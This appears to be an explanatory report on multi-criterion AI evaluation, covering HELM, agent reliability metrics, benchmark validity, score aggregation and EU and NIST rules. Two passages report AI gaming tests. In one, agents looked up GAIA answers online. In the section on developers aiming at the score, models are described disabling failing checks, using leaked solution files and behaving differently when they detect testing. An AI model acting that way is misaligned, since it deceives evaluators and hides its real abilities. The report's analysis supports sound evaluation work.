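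### Thirty language models in 2022

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations. They chose 16 core *scenarios*, or uses, such as answering questions about a story or judging whether a film review is favourable. They used seven kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They measured 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric, and gave every model the same prompts. Before HELM, the average model had public results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some well-known models had no test in common. The full evaluation also included 26 more specialised scenarios. It cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones.

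To measure robustness, the team made small changes to each question, such as adding typing errors, and scored each model on its worst result across the versions. Models that were more accurate on the original questions were usually more accurate on this stricter test. This is partly expected, since a model that can't answer a question is unlikely to answer a misspelt version of it.

A strong correlation across 30 models can still have large exceptions. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. But its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the questions were altered.

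Robustness tests can also reveal differences between groups that don't show up in accuracy. In detecting toxic comments, Meta's OPT was right on 51.3% of comments that mentioned Black people and 50.8% of those that mentioned White people. With altered wording, the figures fell to 8.8% and 24.3%. Since OPT did no better than guessing on the original comments, the fall mainly shows that small changes often flipped its answers, and did so more often for comments about Black people.

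Whether more accurate models were better calibrated depended on the dataset. They were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Liang and colleagues found that the relationship also depended on how they presented the task, which can greatly change accuracy itself. OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when it saw each possible continuation in a separate prompt, but 30.2% when it saw them all together, as in an ordinary multiple-choice test.

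HELM's models are long out of date, and the project is now a family of leaderboards, according to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Some cover domains such as medicine and finance, and others cover aspects such as world knowledge or performance in several languages. This gives specialists more detail, but it probably makes it harder to see how several criteria relate on the same task, which the original grid was meant to show. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026.

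### Five hundred image classifiers

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, measured five criteria on more than 500 image classifiers. The classifiers identified animals in wildlife photographs, land use in satellite images or tumours in microscope images. All three tasks come from the WILDS collection described earlier. Each criterion had a score from 0 to 1:

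- *Original accuracy* is the share of in-distribution images the model gets right.
- *Robustness to shift* is the ratio of shifted to original accuracy, averaged over three shifts.
- *Resistance to attack* is the same ratio when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.
- *Calibration* is 1 − ECE / 0.5, with ECE averaged over the original images and the three shifts. The worst case, 0.5, is a classifier that is right half the time and always 100% confident.
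- *Out-of-distribution detection* is the AUROC for telling normal inputs from ones that don't belong, such as satellite images shown to an animal classifier.

For most pairs of criteria, models' scores on one accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in their scores on the other (R² below 0.2).

This appears to contradict HELM, as well as the close relation between original and shifted accuracy that Miller and colleagues found. But HELM measured accuracy on altered questions, while Corso and colleagues measured the share of accuracy that a model keeps. Both results can hold for the same systems, as in this invented example:

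| System | Original accuracy | Share kept under shift | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| C | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| D | 80% | 90% | 72% |

Original accuracy has a correlation of 0.95 with shifted accuracy, but exactly zero with the share of its accuracy that a system keeps. Original accuracy is therefore a good guide here to which system will be right most often in new conditions, but it doesn't help predict which will lose the smallest share of its accuracy.

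Before calculating the correlations, Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted each group's average from its members' scores. This removes any correlation that arises because one method raises two scores at once. Their result therefore applies to models trained in similar ways, and the correlations might be stronger among models trained by different methods.

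There were exceptions even within the groups. Robustness to shift and calibration rose together on all three tasks, apparently because of models that started from a pretrained network. Original accuracy and resistance to attack had a weak negative correlation.

The study also compared training methods. The table summarises the main effects.

| Change | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
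| Temperature scaling | Calibration | The other scores hardly changed |
| Training on attacked images | Resistance to attack | Original accuracy fell slightly |
| Adding unlabelled images | Robustness to shift, sometimes calibration | Gains varied widely between tasks |
| Combining several models | Nearly everything | Out-of-distribution detection |
| Starting from a pretrained model | Robustness to shift, calibration and out-of-distribution detection | Original accuracy fell slightly |

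CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the work, concludes in its summary that almost all the changes improved only one metric. It presents pretraining as the most promising exception, with a small loss of original accuracy. The paper itself is more positive about two other methods, combining models and adding edited copies of the training images. CSET reports that the edited copies did not clearly improve calibration, but the paper reports that the best of the models trained on them improved most in calibration.

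The paper's focus on the best models may explain some of this difference. The researchers trained many models with randomly chosen settings, then compared the highest overall score in each group with the highest score among ordinary models. A group with more models is more likely to include an unusually good one, so the average model in a group could gain much less than the best one.

Because the correlations are weak, developers may be able to improve one property without damaging another. Temperature scaling, for example, can improve calibration without changing accuracy. But weak correlations also mean that a system's results on some properties give little evidence of how it would do on one nobody has measured.

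### Twelve metrics for AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that may require browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer-service requests for an airline, such as changing a booking.

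The researchers ran every task five times under the same conditions, with the model's randomness switched off where possible. They also tried five rewordings of each instruction, changed the names and formats that the agent's tools used, and made the tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model read the records of what the agents had done and looked for violations such as a wrong refund. From these results they calculated twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1:

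| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost the same |
| Robustness | The share of accuracy kept when tools fail, when formats change and when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration (1 − ECE), discrimination (AUROC), and both together (1 − Brier score) |
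| Safety | How often the agent avoids violations, and how mild its violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability is measured as 1 − Brier score. Safety is separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose quickly. In the robustness tests, most agents coped well when their tools failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

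Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives current scores. These are six of its 15 agents, identified by their accuracy:

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
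| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The most accurate agent has an AUROC of 0.54, so its confidence is barely better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. Its calibration score of 0.80 and predictability score of 0.81 are almost the same as its accuracy. An equally accurate agent that claimed 100% confidence on every task would have similar scores, since its ECE and Brier score would both equal its error rate of 20%. An office that checks the least certain fifth of an agent's work might do better with the agent that is right 74.6% of the time.

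However, the AUROC figures are based on few failures. An agent that fails a fifth of the study's 26 airline tasks fails about five, and repeating the same tasks adds less information than new tasks would. Small differences in AUROC between agents may therefore be due to chance.

### Correcting the consistency score

The tracker's consistency figures use a formula that the researchers corrected after outside readers found a mistake in an early version of the paper. Outcome consistency should be 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task and 0 if it succeeds half the time, and it should change smoothly in between.

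Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of its K runs. The variance of those outcomes, a measure of how much they differ, is p(1 − p). The old formula instead used an estimate of the variance in all possible runs, which is larger by a factor of K/(K − 1), and divided it by p(1 − p):

old consistency = 1 − [K/(K − 1) × p(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − K/(K − 1)

The success rate cancels out. With five runs, the result is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 for any task with mixed outcomes, and the program changed negative scores to zero. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs therefore scored zero, the same as one that succeeded in two.

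The new formula uses the variance in the actual runs and divides it by 0.25, the largest value it can have:

new consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The corrected score is better, but five runs are still too few to measure an agent's consistency on one task well. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run should score 0. But in five runs it will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck, and its average score will be 0.2. With 100 runs, the average would be 0.01. All the agents had the same number of runs, so their scores are comparable, but the scores make erratic agents look somewhat steadier than they are.

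### Are the metrics independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability metrics as independent of raw accuracy. If they were, an agent could not raise its reliability score just by getting more tasks right.

The predictability score fails this test. Consider an agent that is right 50% of the time and always states 50% confidence, and another that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither can tell which tasks it will fail. But an agent of this kind with accuracy a gets

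1 − a(1 − a)

which is 0.75 for the first agent and 0.91 for the second. The difference of 0.16 adds about 0.05 to the overall reliability score, where the gap between the best and worst agents on the tracker is only 0.18. Strictly, the formula rewards agents for being far from 50% accuracy, so a calibrated agent that is right only 10% of the time would also get 0.91.

Higher accuracy also raises the calibration score of overconfident agents. Suppose an agent always states 90% confidence. Its calibration score is 0.6 if it is right 50% of the time and 0.9 if it is right 80% of the time, although it is no better at recognizing when it is likely to be wrong. Something like this may have happened on the tracker. If all the calibration errors there come from overconfidence, the agents' average confidence lies between about 70% and 100%, while their accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The researchers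 report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Some of that improvement may have come from accuracy rising closer to the agents' stated confidence, as it did in the reinforcement-learning experiments by Yaldiz and colleagues.

Even the corrected consistency score depends on accuracy. An agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 for an agent that is right 90% of the time and zero for one that is right half the time. A very inaccurate agent can also score high because it fails reliably. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others.

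The following correlations with accuracy, calculated from the tracker's scores for all 15 agents, show how much this matters in practice.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predictability (1 − Brier score) | 0.93 |
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Safety | 0.81 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.53 |
| Robustness | 0.31 |

More accurate agents may be better at judging their own work, so the high correlations don't prove that the formulas cause them. But AUROC has no built-in link to accuracy, and it correlates with accuracy much less than calibration or the Brier-based score does. With only 15 agents from three companies, chance could almost account for a correlation of about 0.5. Overall reliability is far from independent of accuracy, while AUROC and robustness add more information beyond accuracy.

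Although overall reliability follows accuracy this closely, it improves slowly, rising on the tracker by only about 0.026 for every ten percentage points of accuracy. This is partly because the robustness tests leave little room for improvement. Twelve of the 15 agents already score 0.95 or more when tools fail, and most do nearly as well when formats change. Harder tests might show either faster progress or larger weaknesses.

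### The researchers' own doubts

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call their findings tentative in *New Paper*, a less technical account of an earlier version of the study, and give three reasons they could be wrong. One is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled it before running the experiments. Another is that reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since users might tolerate unpredictable errors if a system failed only 1% of the time. The researchers disagree with this second argument for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, which they think need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

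Their third reason is that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt the trend will stay linear, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The paper adds that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that each agent ran with only one set of supporting software. Switching off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the highest accuracy. Consistency is also not always desirable, since someone who asks for ideas several times would probably prefer different ones.

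Errors in a benchmark can affect several scores at once. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and improved calibration in particular. When an agent confidently solves a task, a wrong answer key makes it look both mistaken and overconfident.

Princeton found that the files given to agents on the GAIA benchmark included the correct answers, and that many agents had visited websites that publish GAIA's questions and answers. The team removed the answers from the files and blocked the common websites before producing the current results. An agent that looks up an answer can be accurate, consistent and justifiably confident without solving the task, so a leak like this can improve scores on several criteria at once.

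### Do different tests of the same criterion agree?

When two criteria seem unrelated, either the properties are separate or one of the tests is poor. Psychologists have long investigated this by checking two kinds of validity. A test has *convergent validity* if its results agree closely with those of other tests of the same property, and *discriminant validity* if its results agree less closely with those of tests of different properties.

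In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several properties with several methods, to check that measures of the same property agree and that measures of different properties can be told apart. An evaluator of AI systems could measure calibration and robustness with multiple-choice questions and again with written answers. Across systems, the two calibration scores should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the robustness score from the same kind of question. If they don't, the scores may depend more on the form of the question than on the property being measured.

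Desai and colleagues adapted this method to study 56 benchmarks and found that many safety tests with the same label disagree. The effect of test design is especially clear for bias. A model's rank on BBQ's gender questions predicted its rank on BBQ's race questions better than it predicted its rank on another benchmark's gender questions. When the researchers divided scoring formats only into tests graded by a language model and all others, format mattered even more, and sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement.

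In DecodingTrust-Fair, one of the bias tests, a model receives facts about a person, including race and sex, and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model scores worse if its answers differ across groups. A model with more knowledge of real income inequalities may show larger differences and so score worse. This could explain why the test's rankings correlate more strongly, though negatively, with those of knowledge tests than with those of other bias tests.

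Rankings can hide differences between individual questions, so Desai and colleagues also analysed single answers:

1. They took two benchmarks and hid a fifth of the models' results.
2. They predicted the hidden results by giving each model one ability score for both benchmarks.
3. They predicted them again with a separate ability score for each benchmark.
4. They compared the AUROC of the two sets of predictions. A clear gain from separate scores suggests that the benchmarks measure different things.

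Separate scores added only 0.011 on average when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, compared with 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Single answers therefore separated reasoning from knowledge no better than the rankings had. The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing tests of refusal with tests of over-refusal. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so doing well on one of these criteria usually meant doing worse on the other.

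The 11 concepts in that study don't include calibration or robustness, but Corso and colleagues provide some evidence about both. A classifier's robustness to one shift only partly predicted its robustness to another, and the same was true of its calibration. They also tried four methods of detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and which classifiers did best often depended on the method. In each case they averaged the results, which gives a steadier score but hides these differences.

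Robustness scores also vary with the test used among the 15 agents on the tracker. Their scores for reworded instructions have a correlation of 0.64 with their scores for failing tools and 0.39 with their scores for changed formats. In the Finnish hospital study, three tests of robustness likewise favoured different models. "Robustness" in these studies probably covers several properties, so a low correlation between robustness and calibration may depend on which shift the evaluator chose.

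Tests can agree with each other and still be invalid, because they can share a fault. Besides failing unprejudiced models that reason badly, BBQ can pass a prejudiced model that recognises the trick in the question. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, one of the researchers on the benchmark study, made this point in a report by the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid. Two tests with the same trick would agree and both be wrong. The researchers therefore want developers to check test scores against how systems behave in real use, as well as against other tests.

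## How can scores on several criteria support one decision?

If a hospital tests two AI systems on several criteria and one scores better on all of them, the choice is easy. Often, though, each system scores better on some criteria, and the hospital needs a rule for turning the scores into a decision.

Suppose systems A and B each have scores from 0 to 1 for accuracy, calibration (1 − expected calibration error) and retained accuracy. Accuracy is measured on familiar cases, and retained accuracy is the share of that accuracy a system keeps on unfamiliar cases, such as scans from a different machine.

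| System | Accuracy | Calibration | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

### Four rules, applied to the same two systems

The *weighted mean* multiplies each score sᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, with weights that sum to 1:

weighted mean = Σᵢ wᵢ × sᵢ

With equal weights, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.80, because A's two strong scores make up for its weak one. But a small increase in one weight would reverse the ranking. B wins if the weight on retained accuracy rises from 33% to more than about 36% and the other two criteria share the rest equally.

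The *weighted geometric mean* multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

weighted geometric mean = Πᵢ sᵢ^wᵢ

With equal weights, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, which is 0.79 for A and 0.80 for B. Uneven scores lower it, and a zero on any criterion makes the total zero. A buyer could easily miss that accuracy on familiar cases cancels out in this example, because accuracy times retained accuracy is accuracy on unfamiliar cases. The rule therefore compares 0.92 × 0.528 for A with 0.80 × 0.64 for B.

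A third rule sets a *minimum* for each criterion. A minimum of 0.60 excludes A, however good its other scores are. The rule doesn't rank the systems that pass, so the buyer needs another rule to choose among them. Chance can also decide whether a system close to the minimum passes. If the hospital tests 400 unfamiliar cases, a system like A that truly retains 62% of its accuracy will score below 60% about a fifth of the time.

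The fourth rule keeps the *Pareto set*, which is every system that no other system beats. One system beats another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The rule keeps both A and B. It would drop a third system with scores of 0.78, 0.75 and 0.70, because B is better on all three.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 0.81 | 0.80 | A |
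| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.79 | 0.80 | B |
| Floor of 0.60 | Fails | Passes | B |
| Pareto set | Stays | Stays | Either |

The Pareto rule needs no weights, but it often leaves many systems to choose from. If the scores of 15 systems were unrelated across criteria, about 3 systems would remain after a comparison on two criteria, 6 on three and nearly all 15 on twelve. A weighted mean, by contrast, can exclude a balanced system that the Pareto rule keeps. If three systems score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two criteria, all three belong to the Pareto set, but no choice of weights ranks the third one first.

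The scale of each score can also change the decision. The study of 500 image classifiers in the previous section measured calibration as 1 − ECE / 0.5 rather than 1 − ECE. On that scale, A's calibration is 0.84 and B's is 0.60. The geometric means become 0.76 for A and 0.73 for B, so A now ranks above B, reversing the earlier result. Choosing a scale therefore also affects how much weight each criterion gets, which an evaluator may not notice.

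### How RAISE turns 21 measurements into one score

Nguyen and Do (2025), in *RAISE*, apply a plain mean to real models. Their framework covers models that make predictions from tables of data, and it combines four groups of measurements:

- *Explainability* has eight metrics. They cover whether explanations match the model's workings, stay stable when the input changes slightly, change when the model's weights do, and are short.
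- *Fairness* has six, all of them differences between men and women, such as the difference in accuracy.
- *Sustainability* has four: estimated carbon emissions, the number of parameters and two counts of the calculations the model performs.
- *Robustness* has three, which measure how easily small changes to the input, including deliberate attacks, affect the model.

Nguyen and Do put every metric on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and average within each group. The overall score is the plain mean of the four group scores. They report predictive performance separately as an *F1 score*, which combines *precision* (the share of flagged cases that are real) with *recall* (the share of real cases that the model flags):

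F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Three kinds of neural network were trained to nearly the same F1 score on each of three datasets. The table shows the results for predicting which borrowers are a credit risk, where F1 was about 0.77 for all three networks. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest of the three.

| Model | Explainability | Fairness | Sustainability | Robustness | Overall |
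|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Tabular ResNet | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Transformer | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

A bank that looked only at F1 would have no reason to prefer any of the models. Their separate scores differ widely on sustainability and robustness, which is good evidence for measuring more than predictive performance, but the overall score is harder to defend.

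The Transformer comes last because of its sustainability score. Without that group of metrics, it would score 0.77 and the Tabular ResNet 0.67. The Transformer's estimated emissions scored 0.97 out of 1, but its group score is low because it has many more parameters and calculations than the other two networks, and Nguyen and Do scale these metrics against the largest value in their comparison. A model therefore scores zero on a metric when its value is the largest of those tested, though that value may still be small. If they added a model with ten times the largest size, calculations and emissions, the Transformer's overall score would rise to 0.81 and the Tabular ResNet's would stay at 0.75, so the two would swap places although neither had changed.

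The weights also depend on how many metrics each group happens to contain. Each robustness metric counts for a twelfth of the total and each fairness metric for a twenty-fourth. The two metrics that count calculations measure almost the same thing, but together they make up an eighth of the total.

On the income-prediction dataset, the MLP scored 0.84 overall but only 0.05 for the stability of its explanations. A small change in a person's details might produce a very different explanation. Raising the 0.05 to a perfect 1 would add only 0.06 to the overall score, so someone who saw only the overall score would probably miss the problem.

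Nguyen and Do themselves consider the four separate scores more informative than the total. On the credit data, the MLP beats the Tabular ResNet on all four scores, although they describe the ResNet as a balanced choice. The ResNet stays in the Pareto set only if F1 counts as a fifth criterion, and its F1 lead of 0.003 over the MLP could easily be due to chance.

### The case for a single score, and against it

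The best argument for a single score is that buyers eventually have to rank systems. A buyer given 21 numbers and no rule for combining them will still weigh them somehow, perhaps by reacting to whichever looks worst, and nobody can check the weighting. When weights are published, others can criticize them and another buyer can change them. A single score also makes it practical to compare dozens of systems or follow one system over several years.

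The main argument against a weighted total is that the weights are value judgements. With RAISE's equal weights, a gain of 0.10 in sustainability offsets a loss of 0.10 in fairness. No measurement can show that this exchange is acceptable, and the people the model treats unfairly may get none of the benefit. A high total can also hide a fault that should rule a system out. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number often isn't enough to describe a system's performance. NIST's ARIA programme arranges its results in a tree, so that evaluators can start from a summary and look into the details.

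Setting minimum scores prevents a weighted mean from hiding a serious fault, but the buyer still has to make value judgements when choosing the weights. A buyer can first reject every system with an unacceptable score, then drop any that another system beats on every criterion, and use a weighted mean only for the rest. It should then vary the weights within reasonable limits to see whether the winner changes. In the hospital's case, shifting the weights by three percentage points reverses the result, so the hospital has almost no reason to prefer A based on the mean.

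### How the use sets the weights

How much weight each criterion should get depends on what happens after an error. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) distinguishes systems that help a person from systems that act alone. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person but not to act alone.

Suppose the hospital's systems read scans, 10% of which are of an unfamiliar kind. In 1,000 scans, A makes about 83 errors and B about 216. If a doctor checks every result and catches nine errors in ten, about 8 of A's errors and 22 of B's go uncaught. A is clearly better here, even though B was the choice under both the geometric mean and the floor.

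If the hospital replaces its scanner and every image becomes unfamiliar, A makes 472 errors in 1,000 scans and B makes 360. A doctor who checks the results would soon notice the problem, but if the system acts alone, the errors may continue for weeks. Retained accuracy therefore deserves more weight, or a higher minimum score, when nobody is checking.

But B's 216 errors under ordinary conditions are also far too many for a system that acts alone, so the hospital should use neither system this way. Setting minimum scores makes it possible to reject every candidate, whereas choosing the highest mean always selects one, however bad they all are.

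The assumption that a doctor catches nine errors in ten may also be too optimistic. In the apartment-price experiments described earlier, people often stayed close to a prediction that was far too high. A buyer who plans to rely on human checking should measure how many errors the checkers catch, because that figure affects the weights as much as the system's scores do.

Averages are especially misleading when errors differ in severity. Suppose one agent fails in 50 of 1,000 tasks and each failure costs $10 to fix, while another fails only once, at a cost of $100,000. The second agent has 99.9% accuracy but does 200 times as much damage. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. They cite aviation, where a system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious a failure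 would be.

Two agents that each succeed 70% of the time can differ in consistency. One always fails at the same tasks, so its owner can avoid assigning it those tasks. The owner of the other can't do this, because it fails at different tasks on each run. Consistency matters more when an agent acts alone than when a person checks its work, since the person can catch either kind of failure.

NAAIMES, a network of public AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, gives similar advice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends mean accuracy for judging typical performance and worst-case statistics for judging risk. Similarly, a company that screens job applicants may want high recall to avoid missing strong candidates, or high precision to avoid interviewing weak ones.

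### When developers aim at the score

Once a score affects sales or approval, developers have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest, which may not improve the property the score is supposed to measure. This is the basis of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistic becomes less reliable when people are under pressure to improve it.

System A, for example, fails the retained-accuracy floor of 0.60 because its accuracy falls from 96% on familiar cases to 52.8% on unfamiliar ones, a ratio of 0.55. Its developer could try to raise the second figure, which is difficult, or let the first fall to 88%. Retained accuracy would then be 52.8 / 88, or 0.60, and A would pass despite being worse on familiar cases and no better on unfamiliar ones. A floor on unfamiliar accuracy itself would prevent this.

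Developers can also inflate a score without any bad intent, by testing several versions of a model and reporting the best result. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 400 questions. If chance affects each version independently, the best one will score about 84% on average. Publishing that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about four points. Testing the chosen version again on new questions would correct this.

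Evaluators can make the same mistake when they tune prompts to get the best performance from a model. NAAIMES calls tuning and reporting on the same questions one of the most common and consequential errors. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70% to 80% of the full set for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result.

Models can exploit a test. The network's guidance lists cases in which models searched for the answers online, switched off checks when their code failed them, or found solution files left in the test environment. Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests they are being tested. Automatic scoring also encourages evaluators to measure whatever a program can grade. For example, an evaluator might count the words in explanations instead of assessing whether the explanations are useful.

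Hiding the test questions removes one of these problems. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data withheld from their developers, starting with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Max Fenkell of Scale AI says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests. His company makes tests for governments, so it has an interest in this claim, but the fresh versions of GSM8K gave independent evidence of the same problem. Hidden questions don't prevent the trick with retained accuracy, though, because the fault is in that measure's formula.

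### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include systems that select job applicants, assess people's credit, or serve as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions.

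This works more like a set of minimum requirements than a weighted mean. On a plain reading, a provider can't use high accuracy to excuse poor robustness. But the article doesn't give a number for any of the minimums or require a measure of calibration. It also doesn't specify a single metric for accuracy, so the provider of a sepsis model might declare its AUROC when a hospital most needs to know how many alerts will be false.

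The EU AI Act does not set the required scores itself. Under Article 15, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with specialist bodies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). European standards can supply further detail, and under Article 40 a system that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal problems and shortcomings in the robustness provisions. Vague wording does have one advantage, since no single level of accuracy would suit both a hiring tool and a medical device.

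Article 13 covers transparency towards *deployers*, the organisations that use a system. The European Commission's *Article 13* says that deployers must be able to understand a system's output and use it appropriately, and that the system must come with clear and complete instructions. The Act's reasoning, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, adds that deployers should be able to understand the system's strengths and limitations. A provider could test this understanding by asking staff to predict the system's output before and after they read the instructions, but the article doesn't prescribe a test.

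Neither article applies yet, because the EU postponed the requirements in July 2026. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, buyers who want these figures have to ask for them in their contracts.

### Voluntary guidance on benchmarks

The American guidance is voluntary. On 30 January 2026, NIST published a first draft of AI 800-2, on how to run automated benchmarks of language models, and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It also says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. NIST has since renamed the centre that wrote the draft, and *Center for Advancing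 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* mentioned no final version in late November 2026.

The draft focuses on what models can do. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to add consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as standard objectives, and to have evaluators report a score for each alongside accuracy. They also asked for three things they say the draft omits: repeated runs of every task, reworded instructions and a check of each agent's stated confidence. Some of these scores rise with accuracy, but even related scores can reveal different faults.

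The international network's guidance, published in July, builds on the NIST draft. It helps most with deciding what to measure and running the test fairly. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or test agents, so it offers little help with combining scores. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

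NIST is also developing a method for building a test around an organisation's own goals. It published a draft, AI 200-2, in August and took comments until 6 October, according to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

According to UK AISI's summary, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision the test will inform, who will make it and what results would change the next step. The hospital could write down before testing that it will reject any system below 60% accuracy on unfamiliar scans. That would make it harder for anyone to lower the threshold later to accept a system they prefer.
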